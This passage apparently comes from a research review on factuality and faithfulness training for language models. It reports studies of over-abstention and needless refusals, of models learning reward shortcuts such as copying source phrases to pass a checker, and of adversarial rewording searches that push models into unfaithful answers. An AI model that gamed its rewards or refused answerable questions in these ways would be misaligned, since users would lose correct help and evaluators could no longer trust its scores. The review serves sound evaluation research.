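On biographies, the tuned model came close to the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 40.47%, but it made 43% fewer claims than before tuning. Correct facts fell by 28% and wrong ones by 52%, whereas dropping claims at random would have cut both by about 43%, so the omitted claims were disproportionately false. This helps readers who want to avoid errors, but those who want information get over four fewer correct facts per biography. FactTune, an earlier DPO method that uses FActScore to choose its pairs, started from the same model and reached 37.97%. That is 1.4 points below Mask-DPO, but FactTune kept 15.93 correct facts per biography, almost four more than Mask-DPO.

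### Why more topics helped

Gu and colleagues also varied how many topics and how many questions per topic they used:

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.04% (894 topics) | 69.03% (one question each) |
| 5,364 | 71.56% (1,788 topics) | 73.03% (two questions each) |
| 8,046 | 77.53% (2,682 topics) | 77.53% (three questions each) |

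For the same number of questions, spreading them over more topics worked better, by 4.0 points in the smallest set and 1.5 in the middle one. The researchers also note that the score climbs faster as they add topics than as they add questions per topic. This isn't separate evidence, because both columns end at the same model, so the one that starts lower has to climb faster. More questions per topic clearly helped too. All of these scores come from ANAH-v2 and the test set of similar questions. The extra questions about each topic were new questions rather than rewordings, so the experiment didn't test the effect of adding paraphrases.

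To explain the effect, they suggest that a model stores topics in something like a network, where related topics lie close together and the model sometimes confuses their facts. Training on one topic would then make the model less likely to confuse it with related topics. When the training topics are more varied, more of the test topics are closely related to one the model was trained on.

They tested this by splitting the training topics into groups nearer to and farther from the test topics, measuring distance with Llama's internal representations. Training on the nearer group gave 73.43%, compared with 68.94% for the farther group. When they measured distance with a different model's representations, the difference was less than a point, about the same as between two random groups. InternLM2, a second base model, showed a similar but weaker pattern. These results support the idea that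 closeness matters and that each model represents the relationships between topics differently. However, even training on the farther group raised Llama's score from 49.19% to 68.94%, about four fifths of the gain from the nearer group. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something more general, perhaps a habit of leaving out doubtful claims.

The researchers argue that training changed the model's knowledge and didn't just make good answers more frequent. If it had only made them more frequent, they would have expected the gap between the models to close when they sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the best one. The tuned model still led by 94.09% to 80.98%. But the score is the percentage of sentences that are correct, so a model that writes short, cautious answers could keep its lead even if training added no knowledge.

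### New subjects with the same kind of answer

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests transfer between subjects more directly, because the model always has to write a long description. The researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of people, of book and film plots, or of medical terms. The models had written these descriptions themselves, and a classifier using their internal states had removed the claims it classified as false. The table shows the percentage of claims that reference texts supported for one of the models, Mistral 7B.

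| Tested on | Untuned | Trained on people | Trained on plots | Trained on medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.6 | 76.6 | 68.6 | 56.8 |
| Plots | 13.6 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 54.1 |
| Medical terms | 34.6 | 53.6 | 52.0 | 68.8 |

Training Mistral on one subject and testing it on another still gave between half and five sixths of the gain from training on the tested subject. Llama 2 kept less of the gain, and training it on medical terms slightly lowered its score on plots. Each subject had its own prompt template, so the wording of the request changed along with the subject. If Mistral had learned to be accurate only after the words "Give me a biography of", training on biographies should not have improved its accuracy on plots and medical terms.

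Shorter answers explain some of these gains. The untuned Mistral made about 63 claims per biography, and the tuned versions made 14 or fewer. After training on plots, Mistral also refused 44.5% of requests for a biography. As a control, the researchers kept the same number of training claims but chose them at random, regardless of whether they were true. This raised Mistral's score on people from 29.6 to 53.4, about half of the full gain, so much of the improvement comes from brevity and refusals.

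Answer length can't explain Mistral's improvement on plots after training on people, though. Its score rose from 13.6 to 59.7, yet it made 10 claims per answer both before and after training and refused only 2.5% of requests. But Llama 2 scored 47.4 on plots before tuning and only 53.2 after the same kind of training, so Mistral may have had an unusual difficulty with the plot prompt that any fine-tuning would have fixed.

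### Short answers and multiple choice

Gains seem to carry over less well when the form of the answer changes. *Self-Memory Alignment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2 7B with three existing methods that use open-ended questions, including FactTune and the method from *FLAME*. All three raised accuracy by about 4 points on a set of trick questions but lowered it by up to 3 points on short factual questions, multiple-choice questions and a hallucination-detection task. The pattern was less consistent on Baichuan1, where two of the three methods raised accuracy on short factual questions by 2 to 3 points.

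Their own method uses DPO on short questions with a single answer, such as the year the first microwave quantum amplifier was built. The questions cover about 20 subject areas, and the model's own correct and incorrect answers form the preference pairs. With 24,000 training samples, Qwen2 improved on every test, including by 1.3 points on multiple choice, a format not used in training. Baichuan1's largest gain was 9.1 points, on short questions like those in training, and it gained between 0.3 and 6.4 points on the other factuality tests. Training on one format can therefore help with others.

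A variation on this experiment clearly shows over-alignment. Zhang and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with short reference answers written by GPT-4, and kept Baichuan1's own wrong answers as the rejected ones. Although the preferred answers were correct, Baichuan1's accuracy on short questions fell from 48.2% to 5.4%. The two sets of answers differed in style, so the model could tell them apart by style instead of accuracy, and rewording the questions would not have removed this shortcut. When GPT-4 wrote both answers in each pair, accuracy stayed about the same, at 49.1%, and when Baichuan1 wrote both, it rose to 58.3%.

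Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, address a different flaw in preference data, which is that people sometimes prefer a confident falsehood. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give a polished answer about Sydney that an annotator likes better than a plain "Canberra". Their method, F-DPO, swaps the two answers whenever the preferred one is false and the rejected one is true. It also demands a wider gap between true and false answers:

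$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO formula. $\Delta h$ is 1 if the preferred answer is true and the rejected one false, and 0 if they are equally factual. The constant $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 100, keeps the loss high until the model strongly favours the true answer.

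They trained seven models on 45,000 pairs. On new prompts from the same collection, Qwen3 8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. Six of the seven models improved, but Gemma 2 2B's rate rose slightly, from 9.8% to 11.6%. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded these answers, which raises the same concern as with ANAH-v2. Its factuality scores also reflected more than factual accuracy. It gave an answer about handling a divorce in secret 1 out of 10, partly because the answer encouraged unethical behaviour.

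The more independent test is TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Its multiple-choice version needs no judge model. Qwen2.5 14B chose the single correct answer 50.0% of the time before training, 58.5% after F-DPO and 47.2% after ordinary DPO, so F-DPO's gain extended to new questions in a different format. When the model wrote its own answers, their overlap with the reference answers fell slightly, from 0.315 to 0.306 on one measure. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to more cautious, concise answers, which is plausible because overlap depends on style as well as truth.

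On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, F-DPO made little difference to factuality. The hallucination rate of Qwen3 8B, which had improved most on the familiar prompts, rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. The untuned model rarely hallucinated on these requests and so had little room to improve, which makes this weak evidence that the training failed to generalise.

### Answer format in models that read images

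Researchers working on vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have compared answer formats more systematically. These models hallucinate when they describe objects that aren't in the image. In one common test, the model describes an image, and in another it answers yes-or-no questions about what the image contains.

In *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared several preference methods on LLaVA-1.5 7B. They measured performance on yes-or-no questions with F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses. SeVa, a method that trains mainly on questions and answers about images, raised F1 from 74.5 to 84.1, but the share of descriptions containing a hallucination barely changed, going from 35.1% to 35.6%. Another method, CSR, cut that share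 to 16.9% but raised F1 only to 76.0. Fu and colleagues think gains depend closely on the format of the training data.

*OViP* (2025) shows a roughly similar pattern. Eight training methods cut a measure of invented objects in descriptions from 7.1 to between 2.4 and 5.7, while F1 on yes-or-no questions stayed between 85.4 and 87.3. The untuned model had already scored 85.5 on those questions, so the weak gain could reflect little room for improvement as much as a mismatch in format.

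Some developers now mix formats in the training data. In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026), the 8,000 training samples include requests for detailed descriptions and questions that call for a one-word answer. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) uses 20,000 samples. Descriptions make up 30%, and the rest are mostly questions of various kinds.

Mixing may not always be necessary, because a model can learn from descriptions alone to answer yes-or-no questions more accurately. Fu and colleagues trained a model with their own method, HDPO, using only descriptions. Hallucinated descriptions fell to 15.8%, and yes-or-no F1 rose to 84.1, the same as SeVa. To produce three kinds of error for the rejected answers, they showed the model only the least relevant parts of the image, forced it to keep writing after the description should have ended, or had it follow a misleading statement in the prompt.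 F1 dropped to 78.9 when they left out the pairs with missing image parts, but this also removed almost half of the training data, which may explain part of the drop.

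## Experiments on following a supplied text and declining to answer

A model answering a question about a supplied text can be unfaithful to the text in two ways. It can answer when the text lacks the answer (over-answering), or decline when the text contains it (over-abstention). Training that reduces one error often increases the other, so a drop in hallucination may only mean that the model declines more often.

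### Two opposite errors

A hypothetical test has 100 questions, each asked twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a passage that lacks it. The table shows how four simple models would score if they never misread a passage that contains the answer.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always answers | 100% | 0% | 0% |
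| Declines half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Declines only when the passage lacks the answer | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A test with only unanswerable questions would give the first model a perfect score, although nobody could use it for anything. A simple way to catch this is to compare how often a model declines in the two situations:

$$\text{separation} = P(\text{declines} \mid \text{text lacks answer}) - P(\text{declines} \mid \text{text contains answer})$$

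This measure, called Youden's J, equals 100% minus the sum of the two error rates. The first three models score 0 and the last scores 100. The studies below don't report it, but it can be calculated from the rates they give. Any model that almost always declines scores near 0, even if it can still tell the two kinds of text apart fairly well.

### The same question with two texts

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such pairs, PFaithBench, in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. One question is when Massachusetts first made schooling compulsory. The sufficient passage mentions that compulsory education began in Massachusetts in 1852. The insufficient passage is identical except that it omits the place and the date.

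The benchmark has 3,344 pairs in four parts. In 1,000 multi-hop pairs, the answer depends on facts from several passages, and the researchers swapped one of those passages for an irrelevant one. In 762 single-hop pairs, a language model rewrote a single passage to remove the answer. The last two parts, with 791 pairs each, come from ConFiQA, a dataset that gives each question a true passage and a version with a false statement. The researchers prompted models to use only the passage and to reply "I don't know" if it was insufficient. A judge model sorted the replies into correct, wrong and declined.

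Besides the two error rates, the researchers report the share of pairs in which a model answers correctly from the sufficient passage and declines to answer from the insufficient one. They also measure leakage, which is how often a model gives the reference answer, presumably from memory, when the passage lacks it.

They tested 39 models with up to 70 billion parameters, counting a model's thinking and non-thinking modes separately. By the averages in their results, over-answering was more common than needlessly declining in 34 of the 39 (their text says 35). Over-answering was more common with thinking in ten of the twelve models that have both modes. Qwen3.6 27B, for example, answered 28% of the questions with insufficient passages without thinking and 57% with it. OLMo 3 7B over-answered on 12% and needlessly declined on 48%.

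The best model, Qwen3.5 9B with thinking, got 64% of pairs right. Gemma 4 31B was right 77% of the time on each half but got both halves right in only 58% of pairs, about what one would expect if its success on one half were independent of its success on the other.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning may encourage over-answering, because it rewards correct answers and often treats a justified "I don't know" as a mistake. Models also over-answer by drawing on memory. Llama 3.3 70B correctly followed a passage that falsely said the singer Camila Cabello's native language is Catalan, and answered Catalan. When the researchers removed that sentence, it answered Spanish, reasoning from her birth in Havana. The leakage measure misses such cases because the reference answer is Catalan, so the judge marks Spanish as simply wrong.

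### A shortcut learned from mismatched data

Zhang and colleagues also trained four small models using GRPO. When the passage was sufficient to answer the question, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1. When the passage was insufficient, a refusal earned 1 and any answer −1.

In two of the set-ups, the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources. One used multi-hop questions with sufficient passages and single-hop questions with insufficient ones, and the other did the reverse. A model could therefore earn full reward by recognising the source, as in the earlier example with datasets A and B. In the third set-up, every question came with both kinds of passage, so a model could not use the source to tell whether to answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with over-answering and then over-abstention in the middle two columns.

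| Training data | Errors on multi-hop | Errors on single-hop | Pairs right, multi-hop and single-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 56.6% and 6.5% | 45.4% and 6.0% | 30.0% and 39.5% |
| Answerable multi-hop, unanswerable single-hop | 63.4% and 2.6% | 1.4% and 61.7% | 27.4% and 31.5% |
| Answerable single-hop, unanswerable multi-hop | 3.3% and 95.6% | 83.2% and 1.0% | 0.0% and 14.7% |
| Both passages for every question | 18.1% and 10.6% | 13.7% and 7.7% | 61.0% and 75.3% |

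The model's errors reversed when the sources were swapped. After the training in the third row, it declined nearly all multi-hop questions and answered most single-hop ones, regardless of what the passages contained. It got none of the 1,000 multi-hop pairs right, down from 300 before training. This is a very clear case of a learned shortcut, and the untuned model's scores show that the training caused it.

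However, the model's shortcut could have been the length or layout of the text rather than the wording of the questions, because multi-hop prompts contain several passages and single-hop prompts contain one. The experiment shows that training a model to decline can make it rely on an irrelevant feature of the prompt, which is a broader point than the critics' claim about wording.

The four models also differed in how readily they learned the shortcut. After training on answerable single-hop and unanswerable multi-hop questions, Qwen3 4B needlessly declined only 9.6% of multi-hop questions, compared with 95.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 4B also got more pairs right on both kinds of question than it had before training. It had already been better at declining when it should, which may have made the proper rule easier to learn.

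None of the questions in ConFiQA were in the training data. Training on both passages for every question improved all four models' results on it. Llama 3.1 8B went from getting 45.1% of pairs right to 76.0% with the true passages, and from 19.1% to 42.4% with the false ones. These gains are good evidence that the skill carried over to a new source.

But the shortcut carried over as well. After training on answerable single-hop and unanswerable multi-hop questions, Llama answered 83.2% of ConFiQA questions whose true passages no longer contained the answer, the same rate as on single-hop questions. The reverse training taught Llama to decline single-hop questions, which made it more cautious on ConFiQA, and the share of pairs it got right with true passages rose from 45.1% to 61.4%. The other three models improved too. Testing only on those ConFiQA pairs would have wrongly suggested that this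 training worked.

Even the gains from properly paired data may be somewhat inflated, because the same kind of automatic rewriting produced the insufficient passages in both the single-hop training data and the ConFiQA test. A model might learn to spot traces of the editing, such as a slightly vague sentence, as well as the missing answer. Unedited passages that lack the answer would make a cleaner test.

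### How the mix of examples moves the balance

In a second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of training examples that were answerable. The table gives averages over the four parts of the benchmark for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Answerable share of training data | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Pairs right | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 48.7% | 8.7% | 33.4% | 43 |
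| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% | 21 |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 52.8% | 68 |
| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 62.2% | 72 |
| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% | 57 |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0 |

The results at the extremes are close to those of the two useless models in the first table. When trained only on answerable questions, Llama answered almost every question and did far worse than before training. A developer who wanted a model to stick to its documents might easily make this mistake by collecting only questions that the documents answer.

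Between the extremes, changing the mix partly traded one error for the other. Going from 50% to 75% answerable examples cut over-abstention by about 9 points but raised over-answering by 24 points. Training also made the model better at telling the two kinds of passage apart. With 75% answerable examples, both errors were lower than in the untuned model, and with 50%, the separation rose from 43 to 72.

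The reward also affected the balance. The researchers repeated the experiment with a reward that penalised wrong answers as heavily as needless refusals. With 25% answerable examples, Llama got 67.0% of pairs right on ConFiQA's true passages under the original reward, but only 1.4% under the new one. A likely reason is that the original reward penalised a wrong attempt less than a refusal, so the model kept attempting answers long enough to learn to answer correctly. The researchers describe the effect of the mix as robust to the choice of reward, which is true of the general trend but not of this case.

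### Models tuned to decline, on a new task

While PFaithBench used test questions much like those in training, *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested other teams' models on questions very different from their training data. The questions are about the video game Minecraft, and the model receives five passages from the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 have answers in that version of the wiki. The other 300 are about features that the wiki documented only later, such as copper horse armour.

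The standard here differs from PFaithBench's, because a model may also use its own knowledge. It should decline only if neither the passages nor its memory supports an answer. It must also admit that it doesn't know. Asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item exists and that it would therefore provide 0. The researchers count such a denial as an error, since the model had no way of knowing whether a later version had added the item. (It had, and the answer is 4.)

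The experiments use three measures. Correct abstention is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model responds that it doesn't have the answer. The attempt rate is the share of answerable questions that it answers, correctly or not. Answer accuracy is calculated over all 700 answerable questions, so a refusal scores zero.

The experiments used three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. Trust-Align 3B and 7B, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2025, were trained with preference data to answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise decline. Abstain-R1 3B was trained with reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and state what was missing. All three started from Qwen2.5 models.

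| Model | Correct abstention | Attempt rate | Answer accuracy | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untuned | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% | 33 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untuned | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% | 53 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, untuned, with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | – | 52 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% | 61 |

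(The two approximate attempt rates follow from the accuracy figures.)

Trust-Align 3B had a high rate of correct abstention, but it also declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. Its separation was the same as the untuned model's, so the training made it decline both answerable and unanswerable questions more often. The 7B model's separation fell.

Trust-Align's tendency to decline persisted on the Minecraft questions despite the change of prompt, subject and documents, but its judgement about when to decline did not carry over. This isn't overfitting to wording. If Trust-Align had learned to decline only in response to its training prompts, it should have behaved like the untuned model when the prompt changed.

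Thakur and colleagues point out that their test, unlike Trust-Align's training, accepts answers from memory. A model that strictly follows its documents will therefore decline some questions that the test counts as answerable. But this can't explain much of the problem, because for 91% of the answerable questions, the passages included the one from which the question was written. A strict but accurate reader would have declined roughly 9% of the answerable questions, while Trust-Align 3B declined 56%.

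Trust-Align 3B was somewhat more likely to decline questions that were hard for its untuned base model. The untuned model scored 43.2% on the questions Trust-Align declined, which implies about 57% on the questions Trust-Align attempted. Trust-Align scored slightly lower on the attempted questions, at 52.2%. The 7B model shows the same pattern, scoring 57.4% on the questions it attempted, compared with about 65% for its untuned counterpart.

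Abstain-R1 did better, but much of its apparent gain came from its prompt. Giving its prompt template to the untuned Qwen2.5 3B raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7%. In a fair comparison, with both models using that template, training raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3. The separation therefore rose from 52 to 61, a modest but real improvement in judgement.

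Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for abstention moves models along the trade-off between answering and declining, but not beyond it. Their trade-off line marks the best results among 40 other configurations, many of them far larger models. The conclusion fits Trust-Align better than Abstain-R1, which matches the correct abstention of Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off, at a slightly lower attempt rate. That is a respectable result for a model with 3 billion parameters. Still, a model can abstain reliably without declining many answerable questions, since the ordinary Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly on 83.3% of unanswerable questions while attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones.

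### How Abstain-R1 learned to decline

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang (not the Liang who worked on *SECA*), Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to decline questions that are clear but lack the information needed for an answer. One example is a request for the value of $x^2 + y$ that never defines $y$. The model should reply that it can't give a value because $y$ is missing.

The model was first trained to imitate 4,600 worked examples from a larger model, covering mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension and other fields. It was then trained with GRPO on a larger set of questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. For an unanswerable question, saying "I don't know" earned a reward of 0.3, which rose to 1 if the model also correctly named the missing information. For an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1 and a refusal received −1. Every reply could also earn 1 point for following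 the required format.

On their own test, Abstain-R1 declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% for the untuned Qwen2.5 3B. Needless refusals barely changed, going from 18.8% to 20.4%. The separation therefore rose from −9 to 48. (The untuned model had declined answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones.)

The gain was much smaller on Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice benchmark that the model never saw in training. Correct refusals rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and needless ones from 15.3% to 16.8%, so the gap between them widened by about 9 points, compared with 57 on the researchers' own test. The untuned model had plenty of room to improve on Abstain-QA. However, the researchers' own test came from the same collection and preparation steps as the first-stage training examples, while Abstain-QA changed both the questions and the answer format. The result fits the claim that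 gains shrink on new tasks, but it doesn't show why. On SelfAware, another unseen benchmark, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. Liang and colleagues give no rate of needless refusals there, so the model could simply have become more likely to refuse any question.

They also varied the penalty for declining an answerable question. With no penalty, the model correctly declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions and needlessly declined 36.2% of answerable ones. With the full penalty, the figures were 68.1% and 20.4%. The gap between the two rates was 46 points without the penalty and 48 with it, so the penalty changed how readily the model declined but hardly affected how well it told the two kinds of question apart. Leaving the unanswerable questions out of training had a more drastic effect, as it did for PFaithBench, and reduced correct refusals to 4.4%.

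Prompting alone again achieved much of what the training did, in this case about four fifths as measured by separation. With five worked examples in its prompt, one of them unanswerable, the untuned 3B model correctly declined 59.2% of unanswerable questions, compared with 9.4% without the examples. Its rate of needless refusals with the examples was 23.2%.

Liang and colleagues, citing two 2024 papers, say that refusals taught by SFT often become formulaic and can vary a good deal when someone paraphrases the question. Their own main experiments don't include paraphrased questions, so they leave open whether reinforcement learning fixes the problem. Their results on unanswerable questions don't favour reinforcement learning over SFT either. A version trained by SFT on more examples correctly declined 78.4% of unanswerable questions and needlessly declined 24.1% of answerable ones, a separation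 of 54 points. However, it was 10 points less accurate than Abstain-R1 on answerable questions.

### Training models to trust the text

Other training targets the opposite problem, in which the text contains the answer but the model answers from memory instead. An early method is Context-DPO, which Bi and colleagues introduced in 2024 together with ConFiQA. It applies DPO to pairs of short answers, where the preferred answer follows the passage and the rejected one doesn't. In the Cabello example, the preferred answer would be Catalan and the rejected one Spanish.

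Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, later compared Context-DPO with a method of their own called CANOE. They built CANOE's training data from Wikidata, a public database of facts such as "Super Mario, country of origin, Japan". GPT-4o wrote a passage and a question around each fact, and the last item served as the answer. This produced 10,000 samples of four types:

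- The passage states the answer plainly.
- The answer requires combining two to four linked facts.
- The relevant passage comes mixed with others in random order.
- The passage contradicts common knowledge.

During training, the model reasoned first, then wrote a full-sentence answer and finally a short one. The short answer earned a reward of 1 if it exactly matched the reference. The full-sentence answer was harder to check, so the researchers replaced the passage with that answer, such as "Super Mario originated from Japan", and asked the question again. If the model could then find the correct short answer, the full-sentence answer earned 1. A third reward covered the format. The researchers combined these rewards with GRPO and called the method Dual-GRPO.

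They tested it on eleven datasets not in the training data. The table shows most of the results for Llama 3 8B. The first four rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last three give the percentage of outputs in which an automatic checker found every statement supported by the source text.

| Test | Untuned | SFT on CANOE's data | Context-DPO | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA: false passages, short answers | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 80.9 |
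| CNQ: false passages, short answers | 45.2 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 73.4 |
| FaithEval: false passages, multiple choice | 52.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| FollowRAG: retrieved passages | 44.8 | 21.0 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| XSum: summaries | 64.2 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 74.4 |
| WikiLarge: simplified text | 77.1 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 84.4 |
| CLAPNQ: long answers | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 64.9 |

Context-DPO gained 15 points on ConFiQA and 17 on CNQ, so the improvement carried over to a second dataset with the same kind of task. It lost 15 points on FaithEval, which also uses false passages but has multiple-choice questions. The Qwen2.5 7B version likewise rose from 61.0 to 70.6 on ConFiQA and fell from 56.1 to 45.7 on FaithEval. All three tests in principle require the model to follow the passage. The most likely explanation for the drop is that training on short answers disrupted how the models handle multiple choice, since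 SFT on short answers also lowered both models' FaithEval scores. The scoring may also contribute, because it looks for keywords and might miss correct answers in an unexpected form. These results come from a rival team and don't include reworded questions.

CANOE raised scores on every test. Llama's reported average gain of 22.6 points is partly due to a change in answer format. Short answers were scored by exact match, which penalised the untuned model for replying in full sentences. If any reply that contains the right answer counts as correct, Llama's average gain is 16.2 points, from 57.4 to 73.6, and Qwen2.5 7B's is 12.3 points.

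The improvements on summaries and simplified text are the best evidence of transfer, because nothing in the training data resembled those tasks. Encouragingly, the model also did fairly well on false passages without seeing any in training. When Si and colleagues replaced the training samples containing false passages with ordinary ones, Llama's average on the short-answer tests fell from 73.1 to 67.8, still far above the untuned model's 51.9. However, that average also covers tests with true passages.

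SFT on the same 10,000 samples left the average slightly below that of the untuned model. The apparent advantage of reinforcement learning rests on an uneven comparison, because CANOE's model practised reasoning and writing full sentences, whereas the SFT model had only short answers to imitate.

When the researchers left out the long answers, reinforcement learning on those samples with plain GRPO and the short-answer reward taught the model a shortcut, which was to copy phrases from the passage. This worked for short questions, where the average reached 66.6. On the long tasks, the model kept producing copied fragments, and GPT-4o's rating of their quality fell to 23.5, from 64.3 for the untuned model. The fragments still passed the automatic checker because copied text always has support in the source. Requiring a long answer removed the shortcut and raised the quality rating to 79.7.

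CANOE's training passages always contain the answer, so training never calls for the model to decline. PFaithBench's results suggest this could be a serious gap, because Llama 3.1 8B became unable to decline when trained only on answerable questions. CANOE uses different prompts and rewards, so it may not have the same effect, but none of the eleven tests gives credit for declining when a passage lacks the answer. One of the researchers' examples asks what Greeks say when they break plates. The untuned Qwen model replied that the passages didn't specify this. The CANOE version answered "Opa!", because in one of the passages a character in an American sitcom shouts it while breaking plates. Si and colleagues count the first reply as wrong and the second as right, but a stricter grader could reasonably do the opposite.

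## Rewording tests on released models

Most of the experiments so far changed the topic, the task or the supplied text, so they provide little evidence about wording alone. Other researchers test released models by changing only the wording of the question, and they usually search for rewordings that turn a good answer into a bad one. They have found such rewordings for every model they tried. How worrying this is depends on how hard they searched and whether the rewordings kept the meaning.

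### How the searches work

The searches all work in roughly the same way. A language model generates several rewordings of a question. The researchers try them on the model under test, keep those that bring it closer to a bad answer, and use another language model to discard any that change the meaning. They then reword the remaining versions and repeat until the model gives a bad answer or the search reaches its limit. They measure how close the model is to a bad answer by the probability it gives to a chosen wrong answer, or by a judge model's score if they can't see probabilities.

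The checker tests for entailment in both directions. One question entails another if a full answer to the first also answers the second. "When and where was Afonso II born?" entails "When was Afonso II born?", but the second doesn't entail the first because its answer would leave out the place, so the checker should reject this pair.

Sharma and colleagues ran one search that swapped individual words and used only a similarity score to keep the meaning stable. At loose settings, it appeared to succeed on at least 92% of questions, but the success rate fell to 15% or less after the stricter entailment check.

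### Multiple-choice questions

In *SECA*, Liang and colleagues used 347 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection. Under the original wording, all the models they tested gave the correct option the highest probability. They then searched for rewordings that made the most probable wrong option more likely. An attempt succeeded only if the model chose a wrong option and defended it with an explanation that GPT-4.1 judged false or unfaithful. They made 30 attempts per question and counted the question as a success if any attempt succeeded.

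The search raised the share of questions with at least one such failure from 10% to 37% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 64% to 81% for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B already failed on most of these questions as originally worded. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, two small OpenAI models, rarely failed on the original questions, but the search raised their failure rates by at least 20 percentage points in most subjects. It worked less well in subjects that rely on recall, such as law and philosophy. The rewordings were usually longer than the originals and used a more varied vocabulary.

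Two people reviewed the checker's decisions. The checker had accepted every rewording they considered equivalent to the original question, but one reviewer rejected 23% of the rewordings it accepted and the other rejected 32%. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be reasonable answers to a different question.

### The same text with a reworded question

Sharma and colleagues applied this approach to faithfulness. They kept the supplied text fixed and changed only the question, so retrieving the wrong documents could not cause a failure. They used three sets of questions. FaithEval's passages contradict common knowledge. ANAH-v2, which shares its name with the hallucination detector from the Mask-DPO experiments, has shorter passages and easier questions. FailSafeQA uses long financial filings.

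The table gives the percentage of faithful answers for GPT-5-chat and for MiniMax-M2.1, a Chinese model released a few months after GPT-5. One search adapts SECA to use a judge's score. The other, PAIR, has a language model repeatedly revise the question using the judge's feedback.

| Questions | GPT-5-chat: original | SECA-style | PAIR | MiniMax-M2.1: original | SECA-style | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
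| FaithEval | 92% | 38% | 50% | 82% | 36% | 60% |
| ANAH-v2 | 100% | 90% | 76% | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| FailSafeQA | 96% | 82% | 80% | 98% | 46% | 86% |

These percentages slightly overstate the effect of rewording, because the scores after a search also count a question as failed if its rewording did not pass the equivalence check. A better measure is the share of originally faithful answers that became unfaithful under a valid rewording. For GPT-5-chat with the SECA-style search, this was 57% on FaithEval and 10% on ANAH-v2.

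The large gap between those two results suggests that false passages are especially difficult for the model. FaithEval requires it to set aside what it knows, and a rewording may only need to make it rely on that knowledge again. GPT-5-chat was much more robust on ANAH-v2, although PAIR still cut its score to 76%. MiniMax-M2.1 was fragile on all three sets.

The samples are small. Sharma and colleagues report 100 examples per set, but every percentage in the table is even. That would be very unlikely with 100 examples and suggests they used 50. The margin of error on the 38% figure is about 10 points either way with 100 examples and 13 with 50. They also tested mainly small models without extended reasoning.

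### What counted as a failure

Some of these failures were needless refusals, which do not mislead the reader the way a made-up answer does. On the open models, three of the searches were designed to steer the model towards the reply "Unable to answer". Between 40% and 56% of the failures they found involved refusing, hedging or claiming that the text had too little information.

The searches on GPT-5-chat and the other closed models followed the judge's score and had no such target, but abstention still appeared in about 23% of their failures. Reasoning errors were more common, at 29% for the SECA-style search and 36% for PAIR. Unsupported content appeared in 11% and 20%, respectively. A failure could have more than one label or none, and at least 19% of the SECA-style failures had none. If GPT-5-chat matched the average, around 44% of its faithful answers on FaithEval turned into something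 other than a refusal.

Some of the published examples are convincing. In one, GPT-5-nano gave different answers to two requests that clearly call for the same list. It named five subsidiaries of Citizens & Northern Corporation, a bank holding company, when asked to list them all, but only three when asked "what are its subsidiary companies?"

Other cases are doubtful because the rewording may have changed the question. MiniMax-M2.1 correctly named the fault that scientists first suspected of causing the 2017 earthquake in Pohang, South Korea. It declined to answer when the rewording asked for the "leading theory" instead. The passage explains that scientists first suspected one fault and later blamed another, so the leading theory need not be the initial one, but the checker still accepted the rewording.

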